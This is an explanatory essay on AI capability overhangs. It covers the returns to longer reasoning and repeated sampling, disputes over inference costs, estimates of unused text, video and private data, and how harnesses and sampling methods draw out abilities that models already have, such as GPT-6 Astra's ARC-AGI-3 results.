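### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question is, so a model that has to answer immediately must find the answer within that fixed amount. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each result in the next step and correct earlier mistakes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes several separate attempts, and a person or program picks the best one or takes the most common answer.

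The benefit of repeated attempts is easy to calculate when they are independent and somebody can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success, twenty give 64% and thirty give 79%. The second ten attempts add 24 percentage points and the third ten add only 14, because the model is more likely to have already succeeded by then.

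Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, went from about 20% to about 80% correct with 100 times as much inference compute, or about 30 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, if a score of 20% costs $1, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100, so the second 30 points cost ten times as much as the first. Ord found similar gains for several other models and tests, but some models level off well before 80%.

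Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes methods for shifting compute in both directions. A developer can have a model reason step by step to get better answers, or remove parts of it so that it takes less compute to run but performs somewhat worse. Ord cites two estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same improvement as 100 times more training compute, which was roughly the increase from one numbered GPT generation to the next. If developers could use 1,000 times more inference compute than they do, the improvement would then be about one generation.

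Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic in 2024. In a table that *Counting AGIs* reproduces, he guessed that letting a model use millions of tokens on a problem instead of hundreds could help as much as a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. By the conversion rate that Ord cites, it would be equivalent to an increase of about 460-fold, which is still large but less than the growth in training compute over one and a half generations of GPT models.

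This reserve is an overhang only while it is unused. Early chatbots answered immediately, so their users left most of it unused. Reasoning models now use part of it, and anyone who already runs a model for as long as its answers keep improving has none left, though a user who chooses a fast, low-compute setting still has some. The reserve is also much larger for one problem than for all problems together. A company can easily use a thousand times the usual compute on a single important question, but it cannot do so for every customer if its chips are busy.

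### The dispute over running costs

The 3D formula compares the compute for running a model with the compute for training it, but it does not show whether anyone can afford to run the copies. A reply on the AI Impacts blog argued that the absolute cost of inference matters more than this ratio. If a copy costs $1,000 an hour, few people will run one, even if training it cost billions.

Sören Mindermann raised this problem in 2021 in the post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*. Many people he knew assumed that the first human-level model would transform the world almost immediately, because copies would be cheap. He pointed out that 750 words from GPT-3 cost 6 cents. The same number of words from a model with a thousand times as many parameters would cost $60, about as much as a good human writer charges. Companies would have to build many new supercomputers before they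 could run billions of copies.

Readers replied that a developer can use a large model to train a much smaller one that is nearly as good, and that OpenAI was charging far more than it cost to rent the hardware. Mindermann accepted that the rental figure was probably more realistic and added a note to the post that nobody knew how inference costs would develop. His worry about price has not held up well so far. According to Aschenbrenner, by 2024 GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release, even though GPT-4 probably had about ten times as many parameters. Mindermann's point about the time needed to build enough computers is still reasonable.

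Ord revived the worry in October 2025 because of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, and most of their improvement came from writing perhaps 30 times as many tokens. Customers pay for those tokens every time they use the model, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users.

He also argued that developers could not avoid this cost by doing more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. Matching the gain from inference would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Such increases were feasible while developers used very little reinforcement learning. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, the next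 tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Ord concluded that further progress from scaling compute would depend mainly on inference, which gives a model more time to think without making it more intelligent.

In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that new abilities often require long and expensive outputs at first, but disputed that they stay expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate of the general trend is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would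 cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its chart, and outsiders can see only a few data points. In a smaller experiment, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning.

Other evidence on prices mostly supports Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, which is Ord's point. The two sides partly describe different things. Ord is concerned with the cost of using the best model when it comes out, and Epoch AI with the cost of matching that model later, so the first can rise while the second falls.

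In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that rising bills do not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more expensive relative to human labour, because models may be doing larger tasks. A model that does a week's work will use more compute than one that answers a question, just as a person would charge more for the week. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at the limit of their METR time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The models fail about half of these tasks, so each success still costs only about 6%, plus the cost of checking.

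Running costs seem more likely to delay the use of a new ability than to prevent it, and this delay affects when the overhang appears. If the best model is very expensive to run at release, its owner can run few copies and there is little overhang. If the cost of the same work then falls fivefold in a year, the same chips could do five times as much, and the overhang grows unless demand grows as fast. Epoch AI warns that the fall in cost may slow, because very small models may never work well as general agents and tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

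### Whether many copies can do what one copy cannot

Running more copies of a model mostly produces more of the same work. It increases capability when the copies work on the same problem, each has at least a small chance of solving it, and somebody can tell which one succeeded.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 copies trying once each have a 63% chance of solving it at least once, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. If a computer can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs and many programs, the copies together can usually solve a problem that one copy almost never solves. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways.

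Without a reliable check, extra copies may not help. If a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, a vote among more copies only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Extra copies also can't help if a single copy has no chance of success. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many tasks that no amount of inference compute had let them do before. For those tasks, a developer with a weaker model had no inference overhang, however many chips it owned.

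Copies can also divide a large project among themselves, for example by each reviewing a different part of a long program. They will finish sooner than one copy would, but only if each part is within the ability of a single copy and the parts don't depend much on one another. If a project consists of 1,000 one-hour steps that must be done in order, extra copies will not shorten it.

Faster copies would finish a long chain of thought sooner. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, predicts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At that speed, 1,000 hours of consecutive human thought would take 20 hours, though physical experiments would take as long as before. Chips produce fewer tokens in total when they have to answer one user very quickly, so an owner who wants the fastest possible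 copies has to accept fewer of them than the 3D formula suggests.

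## Data overhang: video, private records and other data not yet learned from

Training a model on new data can teach it something new, unlike running more copies of it or letting one copy think for longer, and developers have left a great deal of data unused. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes a system's core algorithms from its content, such as stored knowledge and skills. By "content overhang" he meant ready-made content, such as the internet, that becomes available to a system once it reaches human level.

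His example starts from TextRunner, a university project that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. He imagines a distant successor that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a machine's speed. It thinks faster than an adult and remembers more but knows much less, so its overall ability is about human. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent, with no improvement to its algorithms. This can happen only if the system reaches human level before it has had access to the material or been able to absorb it.

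Some readers doubted this. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one asked why a system that reads so fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all until somebody found the right algorithm, but admitted that the sudden ability to read would then need an explanation other than the stock of unread text.

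Language models learn to read by predicting text. They absorbed the content of that text gradually over several generations, and by the time they could read well, they had already read an enormous amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 90,000 years to read that much without a break.

### How much public text is left

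*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, but its 2024 revision moved the likely date to 2028. The first version counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, and that a model could usefully train on the same text several times. Better methods had thus made much of the existing web usable.

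For the revision, the researchers estimated the size of Google's index by comparing how common certain words are on the web with the number of results Google reports for them. For example, if a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google finds it on 250 million pages, the index has about 250 billion pages. That is also their median estimate. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

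*250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens*

The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too low in quality to help. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model noticeably worse. They also count the useful part up to five times, because a model can learn from repeated passes. These adjustments largely cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens in 2024 and 400 trillion by 2028.

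In 2024, the largest datasets with a published size had about 15 trillion tokens. That was 3% of the text on the indexed web, or 7–29% of the useful part. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would have reached about 94 trillion tokens in 2026, which is at least 46% of the useful text and possibly more than all of it. This is only a projection, because the developers of the leading models often keep the size of their datasets secret.

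The forecast range for full use of the stock is 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. A training run that used it all, with the usual balance between model size and data, would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that scale in just under four years, so the median looks slightly early but reasonable. Full use could come sooner if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. Using √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute would bring it forward by about a year. It could come later if developers keep shifting compute to post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

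Experts disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will force developers to change their methods. Bengio and colleagues say the supply of training data after 2030 is unclear.

### From hours of video to tokens

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, estimates how many text tokens the internet's video is equivalent to. YouTube had about 14 billion videos with an average length of 615 seconds. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

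1. 14 billion videos × 615 seconds ≈ 8.6 trillion seconds. Epoch AI rounds this up to 10 trillion for the whole internet, or about 2.8 billion hours.
2. Each second counts as one image, and each image as 22 text tokens.
3. An hour of video is therefore 3,600 × 22 = 79,200 tokens.
4. All the video together is 10 trillion × 22 = 220 trillion tokens.

The figure of 22 comes from a program that compresses an image into 32 tokens. Each token is chosen from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits of information. Text models typically choose from about 65,000 tokens, which carry up to 16 bits each, so the image carries as much information as 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

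Other methods give very different numbers. One model uses 1,024 tokens for an image, while an older study found that a tiny image adds only about as much information to its caption as two or three words. Epoch AI uses a range of 2 to 290 tokens, which it calls an extremely rough guess. The same 10 trillion seconds of video could therefore equal anywhere from 20 trillion to 2,900 trillion tokens.

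Villalobos and colleagues estimate a larger total for video, 1,350 trillion tokens. They assume that YouTube's share of the world's video equals its share of internet traffic, about 7%, whereas Epoch AI assumes that YouTube has most of it. They report using 30 tokens per second of video, but their published total matches a rate of 10. At 30, the total would be about 4,000 trillion.

| Kind of data | Villalobos and colleagues, trillions of tokens | Epoch AI, trillions of tokens |
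|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 | 500 |
| Images | 300 | 220 |
| Video | 1,350 | 220 |
| Public audio | No estimate | 50–100 |

The two text figures are not independent, because Villalobos and colleagues did their work at Epoch AI. Both image figures start from the number of photographs people take, about a trillion a year over ten years. Many of those photographs never leave their owners' phones, so the public stock is probably smaller.

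Even if a visual token were as useful as a text token, images and video would not extend the data supply for long. Adding Epoch AI's 440 trillion visual tokens to 500 trillion tokens of text multiplies the data by about 1.9. Developers normally increase model size in proportion to data, so training compute grows with the square of the data, in this case about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the extra data would last less than a year. Its more generous assumption, that images and video each contribute as much as text, allows training runs about ten times larger, equivalent to a little over a year and a half of growth.

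Epoch AI estimates that all public data in 2030, adjusted for quality and repetition, will amount to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens. It reaches the upper figure by assuming twice as many images and seconds of video, about 100 tokens per image or second, a doubling of the whole stock by 2030 and ten passes over the data. The upper figure therefore depends mostly on several optimistic guesses, and new measurements could easily lower it.

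### Why a token of video is worth less than a token of text

Consecutive video frames are usually very similar. An hour of high-definition video takes about a gigabyte, or 0.3 megabytes per second, while a single high-resolution photograph takes about 2 megabytes. Counting each second of video as a separate image is therefore generous.

Much of what a language model could learn from a video may also be in the words spoken in it. At 130 words a minute, an hour of continuous speech contains 7,800 words, or about 9,750 tokens, which is about an eighth of the 79,200 tokens that the conversion gives for an hour of video. If people talked throughout all 10 trillion seconds, the transcripts would come to about 27 trillion tokens, less than twice Llama 3's training data. A developer can get these words with a speech recognition program, without a model that learns from moving pictures.

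The estimate for audio has the same problem. Epoch AI counts up to 100 tokens per second because a recording captures voices, music and background noise as well as words, but speech contains about three tokens of text per second. Transcripts of the 143 million podcast episodes in one index would total only about a trillion tokens.

Text often includes the steps that lead to a conclusion, as in a proof, a legal judgment or an answer on a programming forum. A video of someone repairing an engine shows what they did, but unless they explain it, the viewer has to work out why. This probably makes video less useful than text for teaching a model to reason in words, though it may be more useful for teaching it how objects move, which writers rarely describe in detail.

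Researchers have found some transfer between kinds of data. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), whose work both estimates draw on, trained models on even mixtures of text and other data and found that this helped. Models trained on both speech and text can also do better than models trained on one alone, and this benefit seems to grow with scale. But Epoch AI found too little research to conclude that more images and video would improve a model's use of language, and it thought their value for reasoning might be limited.

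How much video would add depends on how many tokens of text a developer would need to get the same improvement as from one token of video. If the ratio is one tenth for language tasks, the 220 trillion tokens of video would be equivalent to 22 trillion tokens of text, which is useful but small compared with the web. For a household robot the ratio might be much higher, although ordinary videos don't record the forces or motor commands that a robot needs.

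In 2024, images already made up 10–40% of the training data of models that handled both images and text. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still have trouble counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. Models have more to learn about the visible world, but it is uncertain whether more video would teach them or whether they first need better methods for learning from it.

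### Private records and what keeps them unused

People write a great deal that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. They scaled up each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms, and did the same with Reddit, which is public, as a check. The four results ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion.

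Private messages may add more than 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate is based on the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020, at an assumed 4.5 tokens per message. The tokens-per-message figure is probably too low, because the average message in the sample had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at the paper's rate of 0.8 words per token. Email could add several hundred trillion tokens a year, even if only a tenth of it is original.

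Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding the platforms and messages would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, despite the large volume of text. They also expect this text to be less useful for training than its volume suggests. The average Facebook comment has only 26 tokens, and a model would learn little more from a billion short greetings than from a million.

In their view, using such data would be a grave violation of privacy, since people wrote the messages without expecting anyone to train AI on them. It would probably also lead to lawsuits. A model may repeat parts of its training data, so private details could reach strangers. No single developer could get all the text, because competing companies control the platforms.

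**Company records** such as reports, emails and support tickets show how employees do their work, including mistakes they later correct, which public web pages often leave out. But a firm may have promised customers and suppliers to keep the information secret, and its files may contain trade secrets. Somebody also has to remove personal details, duplicates and outdated versions. A firm might do this for a model that only its own staff will use, but it has little reason to do it for one that its competitors can also use.

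A computer can run **private code** to check whether it works, so in that respect it needs less cleaning. It also seems useful beyond programming. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), cited by Villalobos and colleagues, found that developers could make up for losing up to 75% of their text by repeating the rest and adding code. Owners may still refuse to share code that gives them an advantage or reveals security weaknesses.

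**Health data** are valuable mainly for medicine. Epoch AI doubts that medical and biological data would add much to the total stock of data. Genetic databases hold millions of gigabytes, but at most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person, so much of that data is repeated. For a system that reads scans or predicts how a disease will develop, a small set of complete records could matter far more than trillions of tokens of web text. Such records are hard to assemble because hospitals have to protect patients' privacy and combining records from many hospitals takes a lot of work.

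The number of **conversations with AI systems** is growing quickly. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, which is roughly 46 trillion tokens a year, or three times Llama 3's training data. Most of the text in these conversations is the model's own output, which contains little the model did not already know. Users' replies are more informative, especially when they correct an error or report that a suggested repair failed. One member of the reading group argued against Bostrom that real learning comes from practice and setbacks rather than fast reading, and these conversations record some of both. The company that runs the service already has the conversations, so it mainly needs its users' permission to train on them.

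Copyright also limits the use of text that anyone can read. In 2024, courts had not settled whether the fair use exception allowed American developers to train general-purpose models on published text without permission. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of data, because individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a model had learned from their posts and large publishers could sell licences. OpenAI had already made agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. But copyright could keep developers from some of the best text, because books and professional journalism are more likely to have owners who can afford to sue.

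### Repeated passes and synthetic data

A developer that can't get new data can train on its old data again. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on the same text several times, compared with training on new text. They estimated that repetition could at most make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times larger. Reaching the highest figure would take a very large number of passes, each adding less than the one before, so Villalobos and colleagues assume that the gain is at most fivefold. At that limit, 100 trillion tokens of good text could be as useful as 500 trillion.

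Some unused text has little value for training. In one experiment, researchers got the best results from about a tenth of the raw web text, and adding the rest seemed to be no better than repeating that tenth. The other nine tenths were therefore hardly an overhang, even though they were available and unused.

Synthetic data are training data that an AI system produces. They work best when a computer can check them. A model can write a thousand programs, for example, and the developer can keep the ones that pass their tests. DeepMind's AlphaZero was able to learn chess and Go entirely from games against itself because the rules decide who wins. An essay has no such test, and a model that judges essays may miss the same errors as the model that writes them.

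Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also lose the variety of human writing and produce less realistic text. Researchers have reduced this by mixing in human text. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers now routinely use AI tools to generate synthetic training data, so developers have already used part of this source.

Epoch AI's rough calculation of the compute needed assumes that a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to write a token and 6N to train on one. Suppose this model writes the data for a new model that will use ten times as much training compute. With the usual balance between parameters and data, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so it needs about 19N FLOP to train on each token. To write text good enough for the new model, the old one has to reason at length, which Epoch AI assumes takes ten times its usual compute, or 20N FLOP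 per token. Writing the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on them, so the total roughly doubles.

Developers can probably afford that, but as of 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for the main training of a leading model. The assumed gain from longer reasoning is also limited, since in most cases the output stops improving beyond 10 to 100 times the usual compute.

Generating synthetic data depends on spare compute, so it draws on an inference overhang more than on a store of data not yet learned from. Training on existing data more than once, by contrast, does get more from that data. A developer can start doing either without an outside owner's permission.

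### When unused data are an overhang

The text on the web was an overhang before language models could learn from it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would write about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. The web already had several times as much text, and developers could download it for a tiny fraction of that cost.

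Unused data is an overhang today only if it contains something that models haven't learned and that people want them to learn. A dataset's size is poor evidence of this. Camera makers produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all those sensors recorded for a year, they would produce more than a thousand times as much video as the web contains, but most of it would presumably show empty rooms and parked cars. Astronomy and genomics produce similarly huge amounts of repetitive, noisy data. Some scientific data may hold undiscovered results, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, but nobody can tell how many from the size of the data.

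Developers also need a method that can learn from the data. They have one for text, so good private text would probably be useful as soon as they got it. For video, they may need an algorithmic advance first, so any data overhang there is partly an algorithmic overhang.

Compute is less of an obstacle than the figure of 5 × 10^28 FLOP suggests, because that figure assumes a model large enough to make good use of all the text. A model with only 100 billion parameters could train on 400 trillion tokens for 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, not much more than the largest runs of 2025. That is 200 times as much text as is usually recommended for a model of that size, so it would learn much less from the last hundred trillion tokens than a larger model would. The smallest Llama 3 model was already trained on almost 100 times the recommended amount for its size.

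Finally, somebody must be able to get the data soon. Developers can license data from one publisher or hospital at a time, but each batch is small compared with what models have already been trained on. A change in the law could make much more available at once, though developers would still have to collect and clean it. Platform owners could move faster because they would not have to buy their own platforms' data. Meta, for example, owns Facebook, whose posts and comments amount to almost seven times the training data of Meta's Llama 3.

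The most sudden release would probably come from a better method for learning from video. The videos already exist, and a company with a large collection could start using all of them as soon as it had the method. The new abilities would still appear only after a training run.

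## Elicitation overhang: abilities a trained model has but does not show

Someone may be able to release an elicitation overhang without another training run, just by finding the right prompt, tool or setting for an existing model.

An exact definition needs a limit on cost. Suppose a developer takes a finished model and trains it again with as much compute as the first time. The model will probably become much better, but few people would say that it had the new abilities all along. Without a limit, everything that any amount of further training could add would count as hidden ability, and every model would have an enormous overhang. A budget *b*, expressed as a share of the model's training compute, avoids this:

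*elicitation overhang = best performance after changes that cost at most b × training compute − performance now*

If *b* is zero, only prompts, tools and settings count. If *b* is 1% and the model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the budget allows 10^24 FLOP of further training. That is two or three times the compute used to train GPT-3, but a developer can rent that much within weeks. The definition also needs a limit on inference compute, because some techniques require no training but use 100 times as much compute for every answer. Letting a model reason for longer, for example, also draws on an inference overhang.

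A change that fits within the budget may still add a new ability, because a strong model can sometimes teach a weak one something new with few resources. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore classifies training by what the model could reach beforehand. At one end, training makes a common behaviour more reliable or a rare one more frequent. At the other, the model needs new information, tools or ways of learning. This classification is closer to the ordinary meaning of "hidden", but what a model could already reach is much harder to measure than the resources used to train it.

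### Converting improvements into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made what seems to be the first systematic attempt to measure such improvements. They covered prompts, tools, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning, which is short further training on selected examples. Five extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with five on a reading test, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

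1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new performance *p\**.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of their cases is a model that rates proposed solutions to math problems. Training it on human judgments of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was correct, raised the score by about 8 points. Using 200 times more training compute raised it by 20. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain from judging every step is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more training compute.

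Often the estimate of the gain is only a minimum. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Inference cost, multiple of the original |
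|---|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1 |
| Using a web browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Looking up similar text | Over 43 on one dataset | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one test | None | 5–50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| An agent that tries actions and reflects on failures | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 |
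| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained rater | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training the rater on every step | About 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Better selection among programs | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| The same, plus a vote among answers | Over 6 in science, over 2,000 in mathematics | 10% | Over 16 or 64 |
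| Learning from a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked programs | Over 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 by human preference, none on many tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains exceed 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 5 equals a year of that growth, but only on the task tested. Toolformer did not get better at translation even though it had a translation tool.

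The largest figures are the least reliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. A huge gain on a test may also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on it. For cleaned text plus voting, one way of fitting the data gave a gain of 1.2 million in mathematics. The gain from step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because the large model in the comparison had trained on too little data for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models.

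Gains from different techniques probably also overlap. Multiplying the figures for tools, step-by-step reasoning and a trained rater would give 4,680, which is hard to believe. The researchers found too little evidence to say how much all the techniques could achieve together.

Much of the later evidence consists of test scores rather than compute-equivalent gains. One exception is Epoch AI's rough estimate that reasoning methods give a tenfold saving in pre-training compute, though the post-training in its example would exceed a 1% budget. Developers have made step-by-step reasoning and tool use standard in their products, so part of the overhang that existed in 2023 is now in use.

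### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

Changing the harness can greatly improve a model's performance without any training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the AI benchmark organisation ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter.

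The harnesses differed in what the model could keep from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

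| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter gave a better score for less money every time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. So memory between moves seems to have mattered much more than the amount of reasoning before each move.

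An earlier experiment helps to explain this. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With the new settings, the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a large effect too.

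One reading is that the Standard harness hid an ability that Astra already had. The weights were the same in both tests, and keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no new information about the games. The other reading, expressed in TNW's title, is that the harness that kept the reasoning contributed to the result. The task is harder when a model must decide what to remember than when the harness manages its memory, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its visible notes.

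The first reading seems better for measuring an overhang. The change required no training and made the runs cheaper, so it fits even a budget of zero. The Standard score is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The second reading is more convincing for a third harness that ARC Prize tried, which let Astra write and run code. Astra used it to build maps, search programs and planners for particular games, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

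This overhang existed mainly in the test, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. Anyone who judged the model by its Standard score would have underestimated what it could do in those products.

The choice of harness can also exaggerate progress. According to TNW, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and the change of harness added the other 37.

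### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Further training is harder to interpret than a change of harness because it alters the weights. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes a model's successful attempts at problems more likely. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or brings out those already in the base model, the model before this training. If it only brings out existing abilities, base models have a large elicitation overhang.

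Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving both models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if at least one attempt was correct. If the base model can solve the same problems as the trained model within a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning has probably only made solutions that the base model could already produce more common.

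To reduce the effect of luck, they generated *n* answers to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated the chance that *k* randomly chosen answers would include at least one of them:

*1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers)*

If one of ten sampled answers is correct, for example, the estimated chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The next table shows results for a base model with 7 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems it had not trained on.

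| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much better at its first attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. In a similar comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME exam, the trained model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems. The base model had found at least one sound solution to five of the six they could judge.

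The pattern did not hold on MATH500, an easier set of competition problems. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning methods on it, and all six trained models solved slightly more problems than the base model within 256 attempts, at 96.4–97.4% compared with 96.2%. These scores are so close to 100% that the difference is weak evidence either way. The researchers also found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve.

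If they are right, much of the base model's ability is still unused. Their six methods produced models that solved 24–28% of the difficult problems on the first attempt, over 40 percentage points below the share the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

#### Better sampling from the base model

If the base model can already produce good solutions, it might be possible to elicit them without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by favouring whole answers that the base model considers highly probable. If one answer is 1.6 times as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 6.6 times as likely. Their program writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onward, and tends to keep the more probable version.

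On MATH500, the new method raised one base model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the base model scored 57.3% with the method, compared with 53.7% for the version trained with reinforcement learning, which had covered only mathematics. However, the base model reached 69.0% on MATH500 with an ordinary setting that makes a model choose likely tokens more often, so most of the gain there did not require the new method.

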